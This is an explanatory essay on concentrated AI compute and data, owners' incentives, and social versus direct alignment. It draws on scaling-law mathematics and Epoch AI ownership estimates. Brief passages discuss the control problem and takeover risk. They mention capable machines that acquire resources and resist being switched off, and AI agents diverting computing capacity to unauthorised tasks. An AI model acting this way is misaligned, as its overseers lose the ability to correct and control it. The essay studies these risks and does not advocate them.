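# Centralised Compute, Owners' Incentives and the Alignment of AI with Broad Human Interests

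## The claim and its four parts

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. This definition does not specify which people, but according to one argument, ownership determines the answer. Only a few organisations can pay for the processing power and data that the most capable models require. More of both makes a model better at its tasks but, on this argument, does nothing to make it serve the people it affects who neither own nor use it. Their protection depends on whether the owners are willing to give up some of what they could gain.

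The argument consists of four propositions, and each could be true while another is false:

1. The capability of AI systems grows with compute and data, and a few organisations hold most of both.
2. Alignment with broad human interests does not grow with compute and data.
3. That alignment depends instead on owners restraining their own incentives.
4. The resulting gap between what raises capability and what secures alignment, or "decoupling", is central to the problem of controlling AI.

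Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations or in equivalents of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Scaling laws are regularities that researchers have found across many training runs. As a model gets more compute, training data and adjustable parameters, its errors in predicting text shrink along a curve smooth enough that small runs help to forecast large ones. The curve also flattens, so each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the resources needed for the one before. The curve tracks prediction error, and it is a separate empirical question how much a drop in that error makes a model more useful or more dangerous.

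The owner is whoever has the final say over how a company or government trains, releases and uses a model. This may not be the shareholders or the firm that owns the chips, since many developers rent their chips. Broad interests are the interests of everyone a system affects.

### Direct and social alignment

The distinction underneath the argument comes from a paper for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, say that a system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to other people. It has social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. What separates the two is externalities: costs or benefits that fall on people who never agreed to them and whom nobody compensates. (Their "operator" creates, runs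 and controls the system, which makes it close to the owner as defined above.)

They give an example of each kind of failure. Ted develops software to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. But the software picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and reproduces the bias of past hiring. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the software does not do what Ted wanted. Mark develops a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network. He finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment, because the model does what Mark built it to do but harms the public.

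Neither direct nor social alignment guarantees the other. Mark's recommender passes the direct test but fails the social one. Ted's screener fails both, because it also harms the applicants it wrongly turns away. If Ted had wanted to exclude a group of applicants and the software had ranked everyone fairly anyway, it would have failed the direct test and passed the social one.

Korinek and Balwit also tell a second version of the recommender story, in which the polarisation dismays Mark. They class this version as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The model and its effects on users are the same in both versions, and only Mark's attitude differs. Tests on a model can therefore show that it harms outsiders, but the owner's decisions and internal records are needed to establish whether the owner regards the harm as a fault. The remedy also differs,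 because better engineering helps Mark if he is dismayed, but if he is indifferent he already has the product he wanted.

An obvious objection is that society may have no goals for a system to match. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity's best interests are neither well defined nor consistent, and that promoting the interests of one segment of society predictably harms others. Korinek and Balwit concede much of this. They cite Condorcet's 1785 observation that majority votes can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 result that no general method, short of letting one person dictate the ranking, turns individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking.

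They answer by lowering the standard. Society agrees on how to rank some choices even where it cannot rank them all, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts the generally agreed rankings. Larger groups agree on less, so the list for humanity as a whole is short. Their candidates include avoiding human extinction, keeping people involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons, and not displacing all human labour without making sure that people have the means to live. The standard also allows some harm. A company whose AI takes customers from a rival harms that rival, but most societies accept such harm as part of lawful competition. "Broad interests" in this sense is a usable idea that covers few questions, and a model can take a side on a contested question without failing the test.

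### The control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the control problem in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The chapter describes two relationships. Sponsors want the engineers they hire to carry out the sponsors' wishes, and engineers want the AI they build to carry out the engineers' wishes. Summaries of the chapter disagree about whether the control problem covers both. John Danaher, in a summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, applies the term only to the relationship between people and the AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same pages, applies it to both relationships. Neither version includes the public. Even if the engineers always obeyed the sponsors and the AI always obeyed the engineers, the sponsors could still do as they pleased to everyone else.

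In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom later separated that danger from the "control problem" of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend. He called the danger the "political problem", which is the task of getting the people and institutions whom such AI empowers to use it for the common good.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the problem to fixed objectives. People can rarely write down everything they care about, and a capable machine that pursues an incomplete objective will tend to acquire resources and resist interference. He proposes machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Under suitable assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

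Russell's clearest present-day example is content selection on social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable. This closely resembles Mark's recommender. Russell treats the problem as a badly specified objective, which is accurate if the owner would prefer a better one. But an owner who is content with clicks has little reason to install Russell's alternative. Russell also lists how a machine should make decisions that affect more than one person as an open research problem.

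So the meaning of the claim that decoupling is "central to the control problem" depends on how the control problem is defined. Korinek and Balwit describe control as the challenge of ensuring that an AI system's actions are desirable, which is broad enough to include the public's interests. But a definition this broad can cover goals that conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals that share the word "alignment": reliable performance of tasks, avoidance of damage to society, and avoidance of a takeover by AI. They argue that work on one can set back another. For instance, training a model to make fewer false statements reduces misinformation but also makes the model more competent, so researchers who fear a takeover may object unless the training comes with specific countermeasures. Here, the control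 problem means the problem of ensuring that a highly capable AI system does what people, including the public, want.

### Who has advanced versions of the claim

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the first step of the argument but not the rest. In his essay *All Watched Over* (July 2026), he recalls the California hobbyists of the 1970s who expected small, cheap machines to loosen large companies' hold on computing. AI is moving in the opposite direction. If more intelligence takes more compute, data and electricity, systems grow and become concentrated in ever larger data centres, and the few parties that can afford them may capture all the economic value. Barak worries that concentration of power, in a few entities or in the AI itself, could be the "default path".

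Barak accepts that more computing units will yield more intelligence, but says this "does not determine the social or economic outcome", because people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy. He relies on checks and balances and does not ask owners to be good. He objects to putting a safety-conscious laboratory in charge as much as to putting a government or an aligned AI in charge. He therefore supports the proposition about scaling and, if anything, opposes the one about self-restraint. His evidence is historical analogy, and he does not measure who holds what.

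In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that AI developers cannot align their systems with human wellbeing inside an economy that is not itself aligned with it. They write from post-growth economics, a school that rejects growth in gross domestic product as a goal for wealthy nations. In their account, competition and the pursuit of profit and speed work against safety, and companies in an arms race face these pressures whoever runs them. They therefore attribute the problem to the economic system rather than to individual owners. Their remedies are also systemic: non-profit or collectively owned laboratories, national or international development of AI, caps on energy use, and taxes on environmental damage.

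The account explains why a well-meaning owner might fail to hold back. It is weaker on the claim that AI from a growth-seeking economy will learn growth as its own goal. Training a model to predict text or please its raters does not give it a target for economic output, and O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how it would acquire one. The pursuit of growth is more likely to shape AI through companies' decisions about what to build and sell.

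Other versions are narrower. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that developers, corporations and regulators make the main decisions about a system's objectives, while many of those it affects most have no say. A forum essay, *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, compares AI companies to misaligned machines. It argues that their goals differ from human welfare and that when one company scales up, the others must follow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a risk category for the concentration of power in groups that own or have access to powerful AI.

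At least one frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, shares part of the worry. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of power with the help of AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, and names itself and its employees among the possible culprits. It also lists AI that serves "some narrow class of people rather than humanity as a whole" as a major risk factor. The guidance shows that Anthropic recognises the danger, but not how the company behaves when restraint costs money.

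### What would count against each proposition

The proposition about capability combines a claim about technology with a claim about who holds the inputs, and either could be false. Capability might keep rising with compute while the advantage of having the most compute shrinks. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit The Earth*, model systems that learn to predict text from a fixed distribution and find that diminishing returns eventually leave even the fastest-scaling companies with little lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available as efficiency improves. Mathematical models can show which assumptions produce a lasting lead. Testing those assumptions requires measuring how many chips and how much data each owner has, and the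 gap in performance between the best closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Experiments bear most directly on the proposition that social alignment does not grow with compute and data. It would count against this proposition if larger models, with training otherwise equal, took better care of third parties whose interests clashed with the operator's. Better obedience would not count, since a larger recommender that holds attention more effectively is only better at serving Mark. Comparisons of commercial models are hard to interpret because a developer may also have put more safety work into its larger model, which could explain any improvement. If larger models treated outsiders worse, the proposition as worded would still hold, but the gap would widen with scale even if owners behaved no worse than before.

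"Depends on owners' self-restraint" can mean that restraint is necessary or that it is sufficient. Self-restraint here means that an owner gives up private gain to protect others without being legally compelled to. It is not necessary if systems respect broad interests even when owners make no such sacrifice. Korinek and Balwit describe several ways this could happen, including laws, taxes on harmful uses, pressure from customers and employees, and norms that apply directly to the AI system. Russell expects economic incentives to favour rigorous standards early on, because one failure would damage a whole industry. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. In the model, diversion raises the return on capacity that still does useful work, so prices curb diversion, though the risk of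 a loss common to everyone weakens this effect.

Economic theory of this sort shows that a substitute for restraint is possible. Finding out whether any substitute works requires evidence from deployed products, company decisions and the effects of law. If customers pay for a safety feature, or a regulator demands it, that is evidence against the need for self-restraint, even when the company presents the feature as a sacrifice.

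The sufficiency claim can also fail. Korinek and Balwit reason that a perfectly altruistic operator would achieve social alignment only while he is right about what society prefers, and that he becomes a dictator once he is wrong or society changes its mind. Documented cases of well-intentioned owners whose products contradicted clear public preferences would therefore count against the proposition, as would experiments in which developers sincerely tried to serve everyone but left some groups out.

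Part of the dispute over whether owners' incentives are central to the control problem is about definitions. If the control problem means only getting AI to do what its designers intend, owners' motives towards the public fall outside it by definition. On the wider meaning, evidence could bear on the question. Tests of model behaviour and investigations of accidents could find models that defy their owners and would do so just as readily under an owner devoted to the public. Many such cases would make ownership a secondary matter. Evidence that developers knew of effective precautions and skipped them for commercial reasons would instead support the claim that incentives are central. Success at direct alignment does not remove the issue, since a more obedient system carries out a selfish owner's instructions as faithfully as a generous one's.

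## Mathematical models of whether compute gives a lasting lead

Several research groups have used mathematics to work out when a better-funded developer stays ahead and when cheaper models catch up. Their answers depend heavily on how they measure capability.

### The scaling formula

The prediction error in scaling laws is called loss. It is low when a model gave a high probability to the token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute, the relationship is:

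L = A·C^(−α)

- L is the reducible loss, the part that better training can remove. Total loss also includes a constant for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove.
- C is effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by gains in hardware and algorithm efficiency.
- A is a constant that sets the scale of the loss.
- α (alpha) is the scaling exponent, a number between 0 and 1. The larger it is, the faster loss falls as compute grows.

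*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) provides the most widely used estimates. Based on experiments with over 400 language models, it concludes that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Researchers call this result the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model trained to test it. The law implies an α of about 0.155. At that value, doubling compute removes about a tenth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 90 times the compute.

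The exponent is not settled. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference between this and the Chinchilla estimate to how the two teams counted compute, the smaller scale of Kaplan's experiments and the type of curve they fitted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that researchers who leave out the constant for irreducible loss badly underestimate the exponent. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), finds that the original Chinchilla constants do not fit the data well. The exponent's value affects how quickly a lead in loss shrinks, but the lead eventually shrinks if the exponent is positive.

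### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who start with the same compute. One has a constant training budget of $1,000, and the other, a frontier developer, multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. For both, cheaper hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by about 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply the value of that compute by about 2.8. As a result, effective compute grows nearly fourfold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and about fourteenfold for the frontier developer.

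After t years, the difference between their losses is:

Gap = A·(s^t·C₀)^(−α) − A·(f^t·C₀)^(−α)

Here C₀ is the compute both developers started with, s is the yearly growth factor of the small developer's effective compute, and f is the frontier developer's. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so it cancels. Both remaining terms fall towards zero. The frontier developer's term falls faster at first, which opens a gap. Once that term is near zero it can hardly fall further, while the small developer's term continues to fall, so the gap closes.

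The date of the peak depends on the exponent and the growth rates, but not on A or C₀. At these growth rates, the gap peaks a little over three years after the start with the Chinchilla exponent, and after nine or ten years with Kaplan's. Gundlach and colleagues also consider cases where growth in the frontier developer's spending slows or stops after five years. The gap hardly changes, because by then extra compute improves performance so little.

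The following figures are illustrative and do not describe real companies. Let A = 1, C₀ = 1 and α = 0.154, and let effective compute grow 4 times a year for the small developer and 20 times a year for the frontier developer. (The second rate is deliberately steeper than the fourteenfold estimate above.)

| Years | Small developer's loss | Frontier developer's loss | Gap in loss | Gap in log loss |
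|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.48 |

By year ten the frontier developer has almost ten million times as much effective compute, yet the gap in loss is smaller than it was after one year. The gap in log loss, the natural logarithm of the reducible loss, keeps growing by about 0.25 a year. It depends on the ratio of the small developer's loss to the frontier's, which rises from 1.3 after one year to about 12 after ten. Money therefore appears to buy a temporary lead if the lead is measured in loss (fourth column), but a permanent and growing one if it is measured in log loss (fifth column).

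### Meek and mighty metrics

A year after *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, its team returned to this problem with new co-authors in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The new paper classifies measures of capability by whether the gap closes. It defines a metric as the whole curve that links effective compute to a score. The only requirements are that the curve is smooth and never falls as compute rises, since a developer can always discard a larger model that turns out worse.

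A metric is "meek" if the gap in score between any two developers shrinks to zero when their effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. Otherwise it is "mighty", and the gap may grow or settle at a constant size.

Their first theorem is that every metric with an upper bound, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, is meek. Both developers' scores climb towards the same ceiling, and the frontier developer gets close to it sooner.

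A metric without an upper bound can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. If P(C) is the score at compute C, then P(C) divided by log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, must approach zero as C grows. The theorem also assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The worked example shows why growth must be so slow. The logarithm of the frontier developer's compute is always about 2.16 times the logarithm of the small developer's, so taking logarithms again gives a constant difference of about 0.77. A score equal to log log C would leave a permanent gap of 0.77, and a score equal to log C would leave a gap that grows by 1.6 a year. The square root of log log C also rises without limit, but slowly enough for the gap to vanish.

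Practical judgements are difficult because a meek metric and a mighty one can describe the same ability. If a task requires a model to get T tokens right in a row, and errors on each token are independent, the model's probability of success is e^(−LT), where L is its loss per token. When errors are rare, its error rate is approximately LT. The success rate is a meek metric because it cannot exceed 100%. But an engineer might care about the number of "nines" of reliability, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. This number is a mighty metric because it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

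Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to make fewer mistakes between checks. For her, cheap models will eventually be almost as good as expensive ones. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate, and he will keep benefiting from larger models.

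Fogelson and colleagues quantify this contrast using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. They assume that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget moves along the same trend at about 55% of the speed. With their constants, ten years after an equal start, the frontier model succeeds on one-hour tasks only about 3 percentage points more often than the fixed-budget model. But its time horizon is about 14,000 hours, compared with 67 hours for the fixed-budget model. These are stylised estimates, and METR has since reported faster doubling.

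Chess shows a similar split. A cheap smartphone is already enough to beat the world champion, but not to beat the best engines, which may keep getting stronger as compute grows.

The right metric depends on what matters to whoever is asking, and owners and the public may care about different things. A company that sells agents for long projects profits from longer time horizons. Someone worried about biological weapons wants to know when a model can first guide a novice through the key steps, and improvement beyond that point may matter much less. That threshold is fixed, so if hardware and algorithms keep improving, developers with small budgets will eventually cross it. Restraint by today's leading owners can only delay this unless other developers also hold back. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that export controls on chips delay a rival on meek metrics but can preserve a lasting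 gap on mighty ones.

Misalignment can also look bounded or unbounded, depending on the measure. The frequency of misbehaviour, which a benchmark might record, cannot exceed 100%. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. If ε is the frequency of misbehaviour and the harm from each incident grows by a factor of r a year, expected harm after t years is proportional to ε·r^t, which can rise without limit even while ε falls. Suppose ε falls by about 37% a year, as the frontier developer's loss does in the example. Expected harm still rises if the harm from each incident grows by more than about 59% a year.

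That supposition is generous, because the scaling formula does not imply that misbehaviour falls with compute. Fogelson and colleagues also do not estimate r, so their argument shows that the outcome is possible but does not forecast it. Their argument does mean that a falling rate of misbehaviour on a benchmark is weak evidence that AI is becoming safer. It is even weaker evidence of social alignment if the benchmark counts only failures that bother the operator.

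### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues analyse the spread of capabilities without committing to a particular scaling formula. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money that its developer invests in training compute. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms improve this function over time, with two consequences:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
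- The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which benefits the largest investors too.

The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the improvements that lowered this cost also let large investors build better systems. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and other developers to reproduce them later.

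In the worked example, the frontier developer reaches a loss of 0.25 in year three, and the small developer reaches it about halfway through year seven. The small developer takes almost 22 years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reaches in year ten. The delay therefore grows even as the gap in loss shrinks. Measured lags of open-weight models offer a partial check on this prediction, although their developers rarely have fixed budgets.

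How much the leader gains from better performance depends on the task. Some abilities are useful only above a threshold. For example, a chatbot must be able to write coherent sentences, and the first developers to pass that point may briefly have no competitors. Other tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, have a ceiling beyond which the leader gains little from further improvement and others catch up. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s. In zero-sum competition, however, a tiny advantage can be decisive. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, lawsuits and the contest for people's attention. The meek and mighty classification does not cover such contests, because the reward depends on a rival's score as well as one's own.

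*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides evidence for both effects. The study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50, which is the access effect. At the frontier, the compute used for the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and scale accounted for 80–90% of performance. These estimates come from a statistical model, not from experiments that varied compute alone. The test scores also have a maximum, so the estimates cannot settle whether the leaders' advantage will last on an unbounded measure.

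Gundlach and colleagues separately consider someone with a fixed budget for inference, which means running a model that already exists. Using an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, they find that this user catches up much faster than a small developer and can eventually afford to run the frontier model itself. This assumes that the owner sells access or publishes the parameters. Pilz and colleagues point out that an owner who sells access keeps control and can charge for use or refuse customers, whereas publication gives up that control permanently. Selling access can therefore give users equal capability while one company still decides what they may do with it.

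### Gains made outside the base model

So far, training compute has stood in for capability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this link is weakening. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. Their subject is improvement that does not come from the base model, the system that emerges from the developer's main training and standard refinement. They distinguish three sources:

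- Inference gain comes from letting a model use more compute while it works on a problem, for example by reasoning for longer or making several attempts.
- Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, teams of cooperating agents, or extra training for a narrow use.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised military hardware.

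For inference gain, they cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it generate and combine many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 also outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. For systems gain, their main example is Big Sleep, a Google system that connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. They suggest that asset gain could be large, since earlier research found that specialised data could improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute.

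If such gains are cheap, a developer can lose its lead even if no rival matches its training budget. Goemans and colleagues address the objection that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve. They accept that many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and they expect complex systems to benefit more from a stronger base model, which would favour the leaders. They reply that the additions still let more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if the best performance remains at the frontier.

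The argument only partly supports the claim that capability depends on concentrated inputs. Inference also takes compute, so compute still matters under inference gain, but the advantage shifts towards whoever can run the most chips. A company with a large supply of compute can also run more copies of a model than its rivals, even if their models are equally good. Asset gain may create new concentrations, because some of the assets are held only by governments. Systems gain is the most likely to spread widely, because a design for tools and instructions is easy to copy once it is public.

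### Assumptions about progress and data

All of these analyses simplify, and some of the simplifications favour small developers. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, assume that models learn from a fixed distribution of human text, so little remains to learn once a model matches it closely. But reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and training on model-generated text can teach abilities that human text does not contain. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their conclusion holds in those cases. It may also fail in adversarial settings, where a competitor looks for situations that its opponent handles badly.

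Another assumption is that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues found systematic differences in efficiency between companies, up to a factor of 61 among smaller models. They also found that two models from the same company can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so a company's secrets do not guarantee that all its models are efficient. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the long-run results still hold as long as some shared progress continues, though convergence may take much longer.

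Growth rates may not stay constant either. If capable models speed up AI research, a leader's advantage could compound. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this feedback mathematically. In its calibration, the most advanced AI makes research ten times as fast as AI that has only automated coding, for the same compute. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The tenfold figure is an assumption, so the acceleration follows from it and is not evidence for it. On a bounded metric, the other developers would still eventually converge with the leader, provided their effective compute kept growing without limit. But the theorem gives no date for this, and the leader might gain a great deal of power before then.

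Some empirical evidence suggests that lagging developers catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the areas where their previous model lagged. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, since a model that scored badly by chance will usually have a successor that scores better. Gundlach and colleagues' own check was inconclusive. The gap between the best models overall and the best within a fixed price range had narrowed sharply, but a comparison based on model size suggested a constant or growing gap.

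The rate of shared progress is also partly the owners' choice, although it is a fixed number in the equations. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that advances now reach other companies mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. An owner who expects its lead to erode has a reason to keep its methods secret, which would slow shared progress.

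## Measurements of who holds compute and data

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they have, though this partly determines whether smaller developers catch up. Many of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from chip sales, financial filings and the power capacity of data centres.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run data centres on a very large scale. An Epoch AI newsletter based on the same project gives lower figures, about two-thirds and about 60%, so the rise is more certain than the exact shares.

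Google is the largest of the five. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it held about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of around 5 million H100s. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen.

Epoch compares chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the number for an H100. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s on this measure. The speeds used are manufacturers' peak figures, and real performance varies with the task.

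Working out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia, which makes most of them, has repeatedly told investors that its few largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. It then runs simulations that vary the uncertain inputs to produce a range for each company.

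Epoch's count leaves out chips smuggled into China and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier research put smuggling at more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, but closing the gap with the hyperscalers would take millions. Epoch also attributes a significant minority of the world's chips to "other" owners, whom it cannot fully break down. None of these limitations is likely to overturn the finding that ownership is concentrated.

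### Owning, renting and deciding

Owning chips does not give a company control over the models that run on them. Amazon owns the chips at Project Rainier, a group of data centres it built for Anthropic, but Anthropic decides how to train Claude and what Claude may do. Amazon can set the price, favour another customer when capacity is short, or decline to renew a contract. These are serious threats to a developer that owns almost no chips, but they are an imprecise way to influence how a model treats the public.

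A company that owns compute can rent it to a competitor, which then decides what to train on it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI, which develops the Grok models, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site.

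Control over a model already in use can also be split. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that OpenAI may be unable to redirect that capacity to research. Since April 2026, OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue from these sales. At Google and Meta, by contrast, one parent company owns most of the chips, runs the laboratory and sells the products.

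To find out who has the compute to build frontier models, it is therefore necessary to measure use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
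| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same number, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, although cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain why its share of spending was lower than its estimated share of capacity.

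For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch estimates that DeepMind had about 46% of Google's working fleet, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so the table cannot establish whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. Epoch also describes its estimate for Meta's laboratory, about half of the parent's compute, as rough.

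The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought around 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used about 38% of them. Epoch AI likewise concludes that they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI alone using 10–15%. It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

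Much of the remainder probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics. A large part also runs recommender systems. Meta's feeds now rely on models with the same basic design as chatbots, and outside analysts have estimated that recommendation uses about half of its chips. So compute that does no frontier work can still be used for the kind of product that Mark has in Korinek and Balwit's example.

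The frontier developers' share is likely to rise. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. For them to keep quadrupling, worldwide spending on AI infrastructure, already near $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually.

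### Who holds the data

Data is harder to measure than compute. Researchers can estimate compute from chip sales and power bills, but anyone can copy a dataset, and developers keep the contents of their training sets secret. The evidence on who holds data is therefore mostly indirect, and it differs sharply between types of data.

**Public text.** Nobody owns the basic supply of public text. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes an archive of billions of web pages that anyone can download. Developers of open-weight models have evidently had plenty of training data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in these models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By 2025, recent models were trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than is recommended under the Chinchilla scaling law.

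Text on the open web is getting harder to collect because many websites now block AI companies' crawlers. This favours developers who copied the pages earlier. But open web text is still the type of data least likely to protect a leading developer from competitors. Developers are more likely to differ in how well they select and clean this text than in their access to it.

The barrier to obtaining licensed text is money. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, the discussion site Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Google and OpenAI both announced agreements with Reddit that year. A university or a small company could not easily afford such terms. But because Reddit sold to both Google and OpenAI, neither gained exclusive access. Licensed text would give one developer a lasting advantage only if the contract were exclusive or the price kept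 rivals out.

**User interactions.** Records of what people ask, accept, correct and click are much more concentrated, because a company collects them by running a popular service. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI serves around one billion people. Publishing a model's weights can cut its developer off from this data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that organisations can host open-weight models privately, with no data going back to the provider.

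A popular service can therefore reinforce its own lead, because its users supply data that improves it and the improvements attract more users. It is unclear how strong this effect is for chatbots. Developers with far fewer users have stayed within months of the leaders on general tests, so conversation data does not appear to be decisive for test performance. But these tests measure problem-solving, and conversation data may matter more for learning what keeps customers satisfied or engaged.

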